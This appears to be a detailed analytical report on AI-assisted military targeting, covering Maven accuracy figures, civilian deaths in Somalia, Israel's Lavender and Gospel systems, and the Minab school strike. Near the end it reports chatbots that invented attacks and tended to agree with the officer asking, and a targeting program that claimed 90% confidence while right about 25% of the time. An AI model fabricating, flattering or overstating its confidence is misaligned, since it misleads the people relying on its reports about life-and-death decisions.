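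Radiologists also have no opponent. An armed group can hide launchers under netting, set out decoys or move rockets in ordinary trucks, and it can change its methods once it learns what analysts look for. An expert's knowledge then goes out of date. If fighters start using drilling trucks, real drillers also look more suspicious to everyone. The lesson on generated images has a similar weakness, because it taught the flaws of 2024 software and developers keep removing such flaws.

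The Munich radiologists spent about two to four minutes on each scan. With AI, the experts among them were about 36 seconds faster and no less accurate, but they still examined every scan. An expert who hurries and approves the AI's flags without checking them loses the advantage that these experiments measured.

Finally, doctors can usually agree on the right answer. In the Munich experiment, the definitive test was available for only one of the 20 patients, but two senior neuroradiologists independently reached the same conclusion about all 20. Two senior analysts might also agree that a truck carries a drill and not launch tubes, and the radiology results are a reasonable guide to how well experts would keep to that judgement when shown a wrong label. The results are a much poorer guide to disputed legal questions, such as whether a man who repairs an armed group's trucks is taking a direct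 part in hostilities.

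## Accuracy figures and strike records for the US Maven system

Armed forces could answer much of this question from their own tests and strike records, which cover working analysts and real military images. The few public American figures, most of which became known through journalists, concern the Maven Smart System and the detection models that feed it.

### The 60% and 84% figures

The most quoted figures come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report. Military Times attributes the same figures to Pentagon data and adds that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither account gives the date of the tests, the number of images or the analysts'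 experience, so it is unclear whether the 84% reflects the performance of novices, veterans or a mixture.

Later accounts attach the 30% figure to other conditions. Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in air strikes, links it to desert terrain such as western Iraq in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). That is odd because, according to the summary of Bloomberg's report, Maven's training data emphasised deserts. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays a similar figure from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. That figure applies to the first generation of models in new terrain, where accuracy sometimes fell below 10%. All these accounts fit the general rule that detectors do worse on images unlike their training data, but they don't give a single rate that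 an analyst could apply to Maven today.

The ambiguity of "accuracy" is a bigger problem. If it means the share of real targets that Maven found, the other 40% are targets it missed (false negatives), and the figure doesn't count false positives. If it means precision, the share of Maven's identifications that were correct, the other 40% are false positives, and the figure doesn't count missed targets. As an invented example, suppose an area contains 100 rocket launchers and 900 civilian trucks. Two versions of a tool each find 60 of the launchers, and an analyst finds 84.

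| | Launchers marked | Civilian trucks marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tool | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| Loose tool | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| Analyst | 84 | 126 | 40% |

The analyst scores 24 points higher than both tools at finding launchers, but mistakes eight times as many civilian trucks for launchers as the strict tool does. An armed force would need to count both the launchers found and the trucks mistaken for them to know whether its analysts' higher accuracy than Maven's protected any civilians.

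The two figures also don't measure how well analysts do when they use Maven. If both are shares of targets found, and analysts confirm 84% of Maven's correct marks but look nowhere else, they find only half of the targets (0.60 × 0.84), far fewer than they find alone. If they also search the rest of the imagery, and their misses are unrelated to Maven's, they and Maven together find about 94%.

Reports from Maven's first weeks give very different measures of its accuracy. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, an algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone footage from the Middle East with about 80% accuracy after a week of combat trials in December 2017. Maven reached Somalia in the same month. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that more than half of Maven's early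 detections were wrong. The footage probably differed, but both figures could be true of the same algorithm. If a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also marks 90 bushes as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 53% of its marks are wrong.

All of these figures are now out of date. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing and revision. At that pace, developers would have revised the software about eleven times since Bloomberg's report.

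Probasco also gives a rare example of users catching a fault. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. To notice this, they had to know how the tool normally performed, which is a different skill from recognising a tank. The study does not report how many errors they missed before then.

### A tool that was 90% confident and 25% right

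Analysts could cope with a tool whose accuracy varies if its confidence scores varied to match, but in a US Air Force test reported in December 2021, they did not. The test involved an experimental target-recognition program, which the published account does not connect with Maven. The program did well at first, on one sensor's slanting views of a single surface-to-surface missile. Engineers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, Major General Daniel Simpson said in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

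An analyst who took the score at face value would have expected 10 mistakes in every 100 identifications, but there would have been about 75. Setter and colleagues suggested that analysts could apply a looser standard to the marks that a tool gives its highest confidence scores. With this program, analysts who did that would have accepted many of the mistakes.

An interpreter who knew what missiles look like from above could have rejected the wrong marks one at a time. Even without that knowledge, an interpreter who knew that the training images came from another angle could have distrusted the whole batch. Knowledge of the training data is probably easier to teach, if developers tell users what the data contained.

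Simpson's figure is rough and comes from a single test, and like Maven's 60%, it does not separate misses from false detections. But the cause he described is hard to remove. Defense One points out that developers of driverless cars can collect pictures of pedestrians from every angle, whereas pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce. Drone pictures of an unusual civilian vehicle would be scarce too.

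### Newer results are about speed

Since 2024, officials have mostly published figures about speed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which then ran Maven's imagery models, said one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes in an exercise. A speaker for the program, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, called the models' image-processing speed the best measure of a year's progress. By that measure, the delay had improved by 80%. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding.

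The NGA evaluates its models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has written formal criteria and a standard "model card", a summary sheet for each model, and has accredited two models, one of them in its Maven program. The agency must therefore have test results for at least those two, but the article gives no error rates. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since 2024. Detection has very likely improved too, given the progress of AI since then, but the public doesn't know how much better Maven has become at leaving civilian trucks unmarked.

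### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco's study is the source of the claim, repeated by CSIS, that about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000 that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco says the 2003 cell is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. For the study, researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

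Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* compares the two cells by workload, which the 20 soldiers managed as well as the 2,000 had. This kind of efficiency measures only output, so a cell that handled the same number of targets but misidentified twice as many would still match the older one.

The comparison is also between exercises and a war. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early test in 2020 in which software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Organisers who put out a tank know where it is, so they could count every miss and false positive, but Probasco reports no such counts. A tank is also easy to distinguish from civilian objects.

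If both cells handled the same number of targets in the same time, the claim implies that the newer one had 1% of the staff time for each. Drew Cukor estimated that his people once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By that estimate, even if Maven did all the gathering, the 20 people would have had at most a third of the old analysis time for each target. This is only a rough guide, because Cukor was not describing the 2003 cell and some of its 2,000 staff probably had other duties.

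Probasco reports that Army leaders hope units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. Twenty people have 1,200 minutes of working time in an hour, which allows 72 seconds for each decision, or 36 seconds per person if two people look at every target. Many dismissals would be quick, leaving more time for doubtful cases, but only if somebody recognised which cases were doubtful.

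Airwars describes the 1,000 decisions as an existing Maven capability, but in the speech quoted by Breaking Defense, the NGA's director presented them as a goal Army leaders were trying to meet. Until a unit reaches that rate and publishes its mistakes, the figure is better evidence of what commanders want than of what analysts can do.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Strike records are a more direct measure of outcomes than accuracy figures. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after US special forces received Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Airwars published the investigation on 18 November 2026 with The Intercept, whose version is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's summary gives the figures, each covering two years, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

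| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 or so come from a higher average number of deaths per strike.

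That second part is statistically weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so chance could explain the whole rise.

Much else had changed. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who then led US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for who could be targeted "changed dramatically". Shabibi also notes that officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes, and that the military relied more on private contractors.

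Looser rules lower the threshold for a strike, which by itself leads to more strikes and a larger share of mistaken ones. The table fits this pattern. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an analysis of 884 US air operations in four countries, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, also linked civilian deaths to the rules on authorising strikes.

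The "before" period further complicates the comparison because it mixes strict and loose rules, with the new rules in force for only about its last nine months. Comparing those nine months with the first nine under Maven would hold the rules constant but leave few strikes to count. December 2017 may also be the wrong starting point, because Kraus recounts that the special forces in Somalia initially found Maven useless and disconnected it. The number of strikes it later supported is classified.

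Adjusting for the number of strikes could also hide part of Maven's effect. The program's purpose was to find more targets faster. If it succeeded, some of the 89 additional strikes happened because of Maven, and the deaths they caused should count as part of its effect even if targets were identified no less accurately than before.

The death counts also vary by source. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths over the whole campaign at 91 to 167, counting only confirmed or fairly well-supported reports, while the US military has confirmed 5. The new investigation's minimum for four years alone is 104, so it probably used newer records or accepted a wider range of reports.

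A civilian death does not necessarily mean that an analyst misidentified the target. The Nation's *Death From Above* mentions a case, investigated by Amnesty International, in which three civilian men were driving with a suspected member of the Somali armed group al-Shabaab. An analyst might have identified the suspect correctly but failed to recognize that the other three were civilians.

Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He also acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used it. The data are equally consistent with Maven preventing some deaths while looser rules caused more. They also don't cover the skill of the people who checked Maven's detections, which may have changed with the greater use of contractors.

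### What Maven's defenders reply

Palantir's spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians in them. Their article includes no response from the Pentagon. People who worked on the program have made stronger claims. One told Manson that an algorithm would never have fired the shot in a friendly-fire incident he had witnessed in 2011, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people who say it will save lives "don't really specify how".

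Kraus answers that AI can spot civilians and warning signs that people overlook, though he considers its overall effect on civilian deaths unclear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir demonstration of software that combines several sources of data to establish whether civilians are in or near a building proposed as a target. Such a tool could show an analyst the innocent explanation that a detector leaves out, but a demonstration cannot establish how often it would do so in a real town. The friendly-fire claim is a guess about a case in which nobody ran the algorithm. The 60% and 84% figures, when they were current, were evidence against the claim that the machine is no worse than a human.

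### The vehicle at Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The helicopter attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

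The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026.

By Barakat's account, Maven correctly marked a vehicle, and a test of detection accuracy would count that as a success, though the men inside might have got home if Maven had missed the vehicle too. The false positive was people's judgement that the men were a threat, which they made during a raid, probably within minutes.

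A better detector can therefore put more civilians at risk if the people who interpret its detections do not also improve. Skill at recognising vehicles would not have helped here, but an analyst who knew the district might have expected farm workers on the road after a late shift at the press. It is not known who looked at the detection, what they knew, or whether anyone had time to ask.

### Strikes with no record of AI's part

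The US military may be unable to determine whether AI contributed to a particular strike. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped identify them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, and the military later accepted responsibility and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had been used in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85.

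Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to select the target. Al-Rawi's brother said the strike hit a parked car a few metres from Al-Rawi, who may therefore have been a bystander at an attack on a correctly identified target. Investigators would need a record made at the time to learn whether Maven had marked the car and whether an analyst had questioned the mark.

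## Accounts by people who worked with AI targeting tools

Strike records rarely show whether an analyst questioned what the software had marked. Most of what the public knows about how analysts checked the software in wartime comes from people who did the checking or commanded others who did. Nearly all of them spoke anonymously, and Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. Outsiders therefore cannot verify most of what they say, or tell whether two newspapers interviewed the same person. Each witness also saw only part of the process. Soldiers in a targeting room can describe their own shifts but not what was typical across a war, and generals may not know how closely tired officers follow the rules.

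### What Lavender and Gospel did

Israel began bombing Gaza in October 2023 with a bank of targets that analysts had compiled over years, and the bank soon ran low. The military refilled it using Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), according to a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Gospel combined the results of hundreds of predictive algorithms, and analysts could query it for the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine generated 100 a day.

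Lavender gave each person a score for how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed phone number or address. Once the war had driven most of Gaza's people from their homes, a change of address would have been a much weaker sign of militancy than in peacetime. Unless the developers adjusted for this, the tool probably became less accurate just as the army began to rely on it. According to press accounts summarised by The Conversation, a third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when people on Lavender's list came home, often to their families. A strike on the home of someone wrongly listed could therefore kill the whole household.

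### The 20-second reviews

The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender to the public in April 2024, in the magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets, according to the article's text as reposted by iSideWith. They said the army treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". Lavender's list held as many as 37,000 people, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the *Guardian*, so the *Guardian*'s coverage is not independent confirmation.

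The most quoted detail is that one of the six officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure that the person was male, according to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024). This describes one officer's habit, though retellings can easily turn it into the army's standard review time. A broader and more important claim in the same passage is that, early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. If this is right, the rules allowed experts and novices alike to skip the check.

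According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the Israeli military replied that the data were only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions. This is consistent with the officer's account, because approving a name after a glance is still a human decision. The two sides disagree about how carefully people made these decisions, and the military published no record of review times that could settle the disagreement.

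Later reporting suggests that 20 seconds was not typical. The *Post* spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and reported that vetting a target from Lavender or Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. About 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If 300 people worked 12 hours a day and did nothing else, they could spend five hours on each of 37,000 names and finish in about 51 days. At 20 seconds a name, they would finish in about 40 minutes. The soldiers had other work, including Gospel's targets, but the length of the list alone did not make 20-second reviews necessary.

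The *Post*'s sources nevertheless support the claim that checks were sometimes skipped. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, and two people said the army reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some personnel in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the predictions at all. Another person said that at times the only check required was that the target was male. The accounts are compatible if they describe different units, or different steps such as an analyst's research and an officer's later approval. But the person who told the *Post* about the male-only check may also have been one of +972's six sources, in which case the *Post*'s report adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

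The soldier described the personnel who skipped corroboration as poorly trained in using the technology. This is one of the few direct claims by an insider that a lack of skill led to unchecked strikes. Another source blamed superiors, saying they first cut the intelligence work in half and then "sometimes cut all the work". Training would help soldiers who did not know how to check a prediction, but it would achieve little if their commanders had stopped asking for checks.

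### A 10% error rate

According to the *Inquirer*, +972 also reported that Lavender was wrong in 10% of cases. Like the test scores for Maven, this error rate could mean several things. It probably means that one name in ten on the list was wrong, or about 3,700 out of 37,000. It can't mean that Lavender wrongly marked 10% of all the civilians in Gaza, a territory of about two million people, because the list would then have been several times longer.

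An officer who checks only whether a target is male would remove the women from the 3,700 people wrongly flagged and approve everyone else. A more thorough check could catch many more errors. In the invented district used earlier to explain precision, a novice approved 30% of wrong flags and a careful expert 5%. At those rates, a novice would approve 1,110 of the 3,700 and an expert 185. Expertise can therefore matter a great deal even when a tool is right nine times in ten, provided the expert has time to check each target and is required to do so.

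The 10% figure may also leave out some mistakes, depending on what counted as one. Lavender predicted whether someone belonged to an armed group, and soldiers used facial recognition to find the people on its list. The *Post*'s source said the matches appeared accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed the people were still active members. A man who left Hamas years ago and now drives a taxi could count as a correct identification in a test of the software, although he is a civilian. An analyst would have to know what he does now to catch the mistake.

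### Fewer Arabic specialists

The *Post*'s strongest evidence on expertise concerns Unit 8200, the signals intelligence division that built many of these tools. Yossi Sariel, who took command in February 2021, had argued in a book that within five years AI could replace 80% of intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. Three people said that under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, the unit hired more engineers, cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining.

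According to one person, 60% of the unit's staff had engineering or technical jobs by October 2023. Ynet's *Man replaced by machine*, an Israeli summary of the investigation, describes this as double the percentage of a decade earlier. The share of other staff would then have fallen from about 70% to 40%. If the unit stayed the same size, it lost more than two fifths of those other staff; if it grew, it lost fewer. Neither account gives the number of Arabic specialists among those who left.

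Two former senior military leaders said an internal audit had found that some of the AI systems for Arabic misunderstood key slang words and phrases. Two people also described an audit in which a language tool was less accurate than a human officer. The best-known example comes from one insider rather than an audit. This person said that Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and that the software could not distinguish coded conversations from ordinary ones.

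When "watermelon" can be code for a bomb, software that ignores the word will miss threats, but software that flags every use will also flag greengrocers, whom analysts must then clear. A fluent listener can use the rest of the conversation to judge what the word means. To take two invented examples, a caller who asks for two ripe watermelons and complains about the price is probably shopping, while one who says a watermelon has to reach a garage before dawn deserves attention. The word "pipes" in the well-driller's phone call poses the same problem, and an engineer who knows how the language model works may still not know what the caller means.

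By these accounts, the unit was cutting back on the kind of knowledge that its own audit found the software lacked. None of the sources gives the number of targeting errors that resulted, and a smaller group of Arabic speakers might have coped if the unit had sent them the doubtful cases. However, three sources said that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 the unit looked for more Arabic-speaking analysts, including some to evaluate and criticise AI systems. Because hiring is costly, this suggests that commanders also saw a gap, though they may have been reacting mainly to the unit's failure to foresee the attack.

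That failure also shows that an analyst's skill is of little use if nobody with authority listens. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Two former senior leaders blamed the emphasis on technology, saying it had weakened a custom of letting junior analysts take warnings directly to top commanders. They may be right, but intelligence services without AI have also ignored good warnings. Some of the unit's critics had also lost an argument about its future, and Sariel declined to give his side.

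### Reports that left out the source

One former senior official said that reports to Israeli commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. Analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but commanders reading the report could not. Another former official told the *Post* that "everything was treated as the same" and doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew the difference.

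A commander cannot adjust trust in a tool without knowing when the tool has been used. The Israeli personnel in the strike-approval experiment were warier of AI recommendations than of human ones, but the researchers had told them which was which. In a headquarters where reports omit the source, commanders cannot know when to apply that caution. The omission also hides shared errors, such as an algorithm and an analyst both relying on the same old phone record.

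In another case, a soldier saw the flaw in a tool, but his unit used it anyway. Commanders had ordered the unit to estimate civilian presence for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The analysts divided the number of people in a district, inferred from phones connecting to a nearby mast, by the number who normally lived there. If a building's estimated occupancy was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander for a decision.

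The soldier objected that this method missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off or out of power. Suppose 4,000 of a district's 10,000 residents have stayed and half of them have a working phone. The analysts would count 2,000 people and estimate 20% occupancy, so the light would turn green, although the true figure is 40%. A block with 50 residents would have about 20 people inside, and more if neighbours had sheltered there. The soldier thought calling residents would have been more accurate but much slower. Analysts needed no special training to see the problem, but they did need permission to make the estimate another way.

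### The case for the tools

The Israeli military calls claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark". It told the *Post* that, if anything, the tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", and an intelligence official said that an officer must approve every recommendation. The argument is reasonable, since an analyst who can see drone footage, phone data and satellite images together should make fewer mistakes than one who sees only an old photograph. But an official spokesperson has as clear an interest in how the tools are judged as a disillusioned soldier does, and the statement included no error rates from before and after the tools were introduced.

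Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, believes Western armed forces must adopt AI to keep up with rivals such as China. He called AI a game-changer for pace but did not think it was one for quality.

Some of AI's defenders say that critics blame the software for a policy decision. Katrina Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, described this view on Fresh Air's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026). Mimran said that in 2014 Israel accepted the death of one civilian to kill a high-level militant. According to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, Israel accepted about 15 civilian deaths to kill a low-level militant in this war. Civilians killed under such a rule would die even if analysts identified every target perfectly. The effects of the policy and the software are hard to separate, though, because a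 rule that permits strikes on low-level members leads to far more strikes if software can supply thousands of names. Other people told Manson that an army with more capacity to kill will use it.

American officials tend to defend AI by pointing to human weakness. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a demonstration reported by DefenseScoop (2026) that people who watch screens "get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things". Stanley, who had earlier led Project Maven, was describing staff who watched drone video for up to 16 hours a day. Manson said on GZERO World's *AI Goes to War* (2026) that analysts watched perhaps 4% of the footage before Maven. Kraus recounts from her book that during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

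These are convincing examples of false negatives, since expertise cannot help with footage that nobody watches. The Israeli critics mostly describe false positives, people and places that the software marked and nobody checked properly. Both groups can be right about what they saw. After a tool finds the man in the bushes, somebody still has to work out whether he is a fighter or a farmer who is afraid of the soldiers.

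### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson's book draws on hundreds of interviews. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she told Hendrix (2026) that the 18th Airborne Corps had given her an unclassified demonstration of Maven, and that she spoke to Drew Cukor, the project's first chief, every Friday for a year. Kraus wonders whether the military sometimes showed her a curated view. A curated view would presumably be flattering, which makes the unflattering details more believable, such as the C-plus grade Maven got from one senior commander who used it in 2023.

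The account that reveals most about analyst skill comes from an army artillery targeter. He was sceptical of the software at first but was won over by it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why it had flagged them. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) presents his account as a warning about speed, while Kraus presents it as a sign that people are playing a smaller part in targeting.

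The targeter may have had good reason to speed up. If he checked a few hundred detections and found nearly all of them right, working faster would be calibrated trust. It would become automation bias if he kept the same pace when the detections got worse. Neither account gives the number of detections he accepted or the share that were wrong, so an outsider cannot tell whether his trust was justified. He could not easily have told either, because someone who sees no reasons for a detection and hears nothing about the result has no way to notice a decline.

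Surveys of officers' attitudes to AI can't fully predict how they will behave once they have used it. Manson says that in Project Maven's early days, its team constantly met operators who said they did not trust AI and had their own way of targeting. At least one sceptic changed his mind and his behaviour after using the tool for a while. Officers who now tell a researcher that they would never fully trust AI may do the same.

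Maven's models had been trained on images of the Middle East and could not recognise Russian tanks in the snow in Ukraine. Accuracy fell to about 30%, Manson said on GZERO World, and rose again after developers collected new images and retrained the models, sometimes overnight. In those first weeks, a targeter who clicked "accept" out of habit would have approved many mistakes.

Another case from Ukraine is the reverse of the well-driller's. An object looked like an ordinary truck in the information the Ukrainians had, but American data showed that it was a mobile missile launcher. US personnel told the Ukrainians to trust them and hit it. Manson presents the identification as correct, and the case shows how better data can reveal what a skilled analyst would miss. But the Ukrainians could not check the identification, so even an analyst with twenty years' experience would have had to decide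 whether to believe the Americans.

The 18th Airborne Corps also reduced the number of points where a person could object. In the process it demonstrated to Manson, people had been present at six decision points. With AI, the corps removed them from three and had them only supervise at a fourth, where they could step in, so a person had to act at just two. If every check caught half of the remaining errors, six checks would let through fewer than 2% of them and two checks would let through 25%. The real loss is probably smaller, because people who read the same target folder tend to miss the same things, and some of the removed steps may have involved little judgement. Manson told Bateman in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the assurance that a human will always decide is therefore insufficient. She wants to know how long the person had, and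 whether they would doubt the machine or themselves first.

### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

According to CSIS, an anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says in Manson's book that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. That fivefold increase matches the rise Manson reports, from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000.

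The figure of 5,000 is probably what the system could handle, because every known count of actual work is far lower. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by the US Congress's auditors (GAO), found that the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in one operation. Officials there believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000 in the future. According to Kraus, the corps passed along 267 targets on its busiest day of supporting Ukraine. Manson put US strikes in the first ten days of the war with Iran at about 6,000, or about 600 a day. "Processing" a target may also mean only sorting it and writing it up, and many processed targets presumably never reach a commander.

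If the same number of analysts handle five times as many targets, each target gets a fifth of the time. An analyst who used to spend ten minutes on a target would have two. If eight of the ten minutes went to collecting reports and typing, and a language model now does all of that, the analyst still has the same two minutes for checking. If five of the ten minutes went to checking, the analyst has to cut three of them. Whether analysts can handle the increase without checking less carefully therefore depends on how much of the old time they spent on judgement, and officials have not published that.

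Language models also introduce errors that analysts have to catch. Manson has met many people, some in the military, who are frustrated by chatbots' answers, which have sometimes included attacks that never happened. A former adviser to Central Command told her that chatbots also tend to agree with the person asking, so an officer who already suspects the well-driller may get a summary that supports the suspicion. People at the geospatial agency said they were building in automatic checks against this, but she has not seen the checks work. She says some US agencies now issue intelligence documents that AI alone has written and no person has read. An analyst who receives one would need to know that they may be the first person who could notice a mistake.

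## Investigations of the Minab school strike and earlier errors

Most insiders saw only one step of the targeting process, but investigators of a failed strike can trace a mistake through every check that should have caught it. The most revealing recent case is the US missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

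The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not released its report. Nearly everything the public knows about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN. Bloomberg wrote the fullest account, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said they could share only part of what they knew.

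### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Brumfiel (2026). The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the wall was already there in mid-2015. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

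Brumfiel also reports that another wall separated a clinic from the base between 2022 and 2024. The base stayed in military use, however, and Reuters' *US probe into strike on Iran girls' school near conclusion* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper of Central Command described it as an active cruise missile base. The American target record was therefore accurate about the base but not about the school beside it.

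An American intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, also based on Bloomberg's reporting, says the analyst typed the remark into a tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so it had no effect. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. Kaine (2026), a US senator who has pressed the Pentagon to release its report, wrote that the military had continued to revalidate the school as a target.

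The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering data by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule. At least two systems in which analysts comment on imagery have historically not been connected to MIDB, so the remark about Minab was probably not the only one that failed to reach the database.

### The weeks before the strike

As war approached, analysts tried to update the records but did not finish. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises a CNN report that they started with mobile targets and the most threatening sites, and left fixed sites such as the one in Minab until later. This order makes sense for an armed force worried about missing a missile launcher, but it protects less against false positives, because the use of a fixed site can still change.

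In 2017 the United States began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the critical ones took more than a year. In Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, after what a group of senators called weeks of planning.

The target-development software contained alerts that old records needed rechecking. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders set the alerts aside for "expediency" and approved the strikes. The sources said this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

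The Minab site went into the Maven Smart System with its old label, and the system recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Maven did in several minutes much of the target-list preparation that staff had spent hours on in past conflicts. Some Central Command personnel also expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why.

Two further checks could have caught the error, but both depended on someone becoming suspicious. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but this vetting either did not include the school or failed to identify it. Human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If they had noticed anything odd, they could have requested a computer comparison of old and new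 satellite images, but it is unclear whether anybody did.

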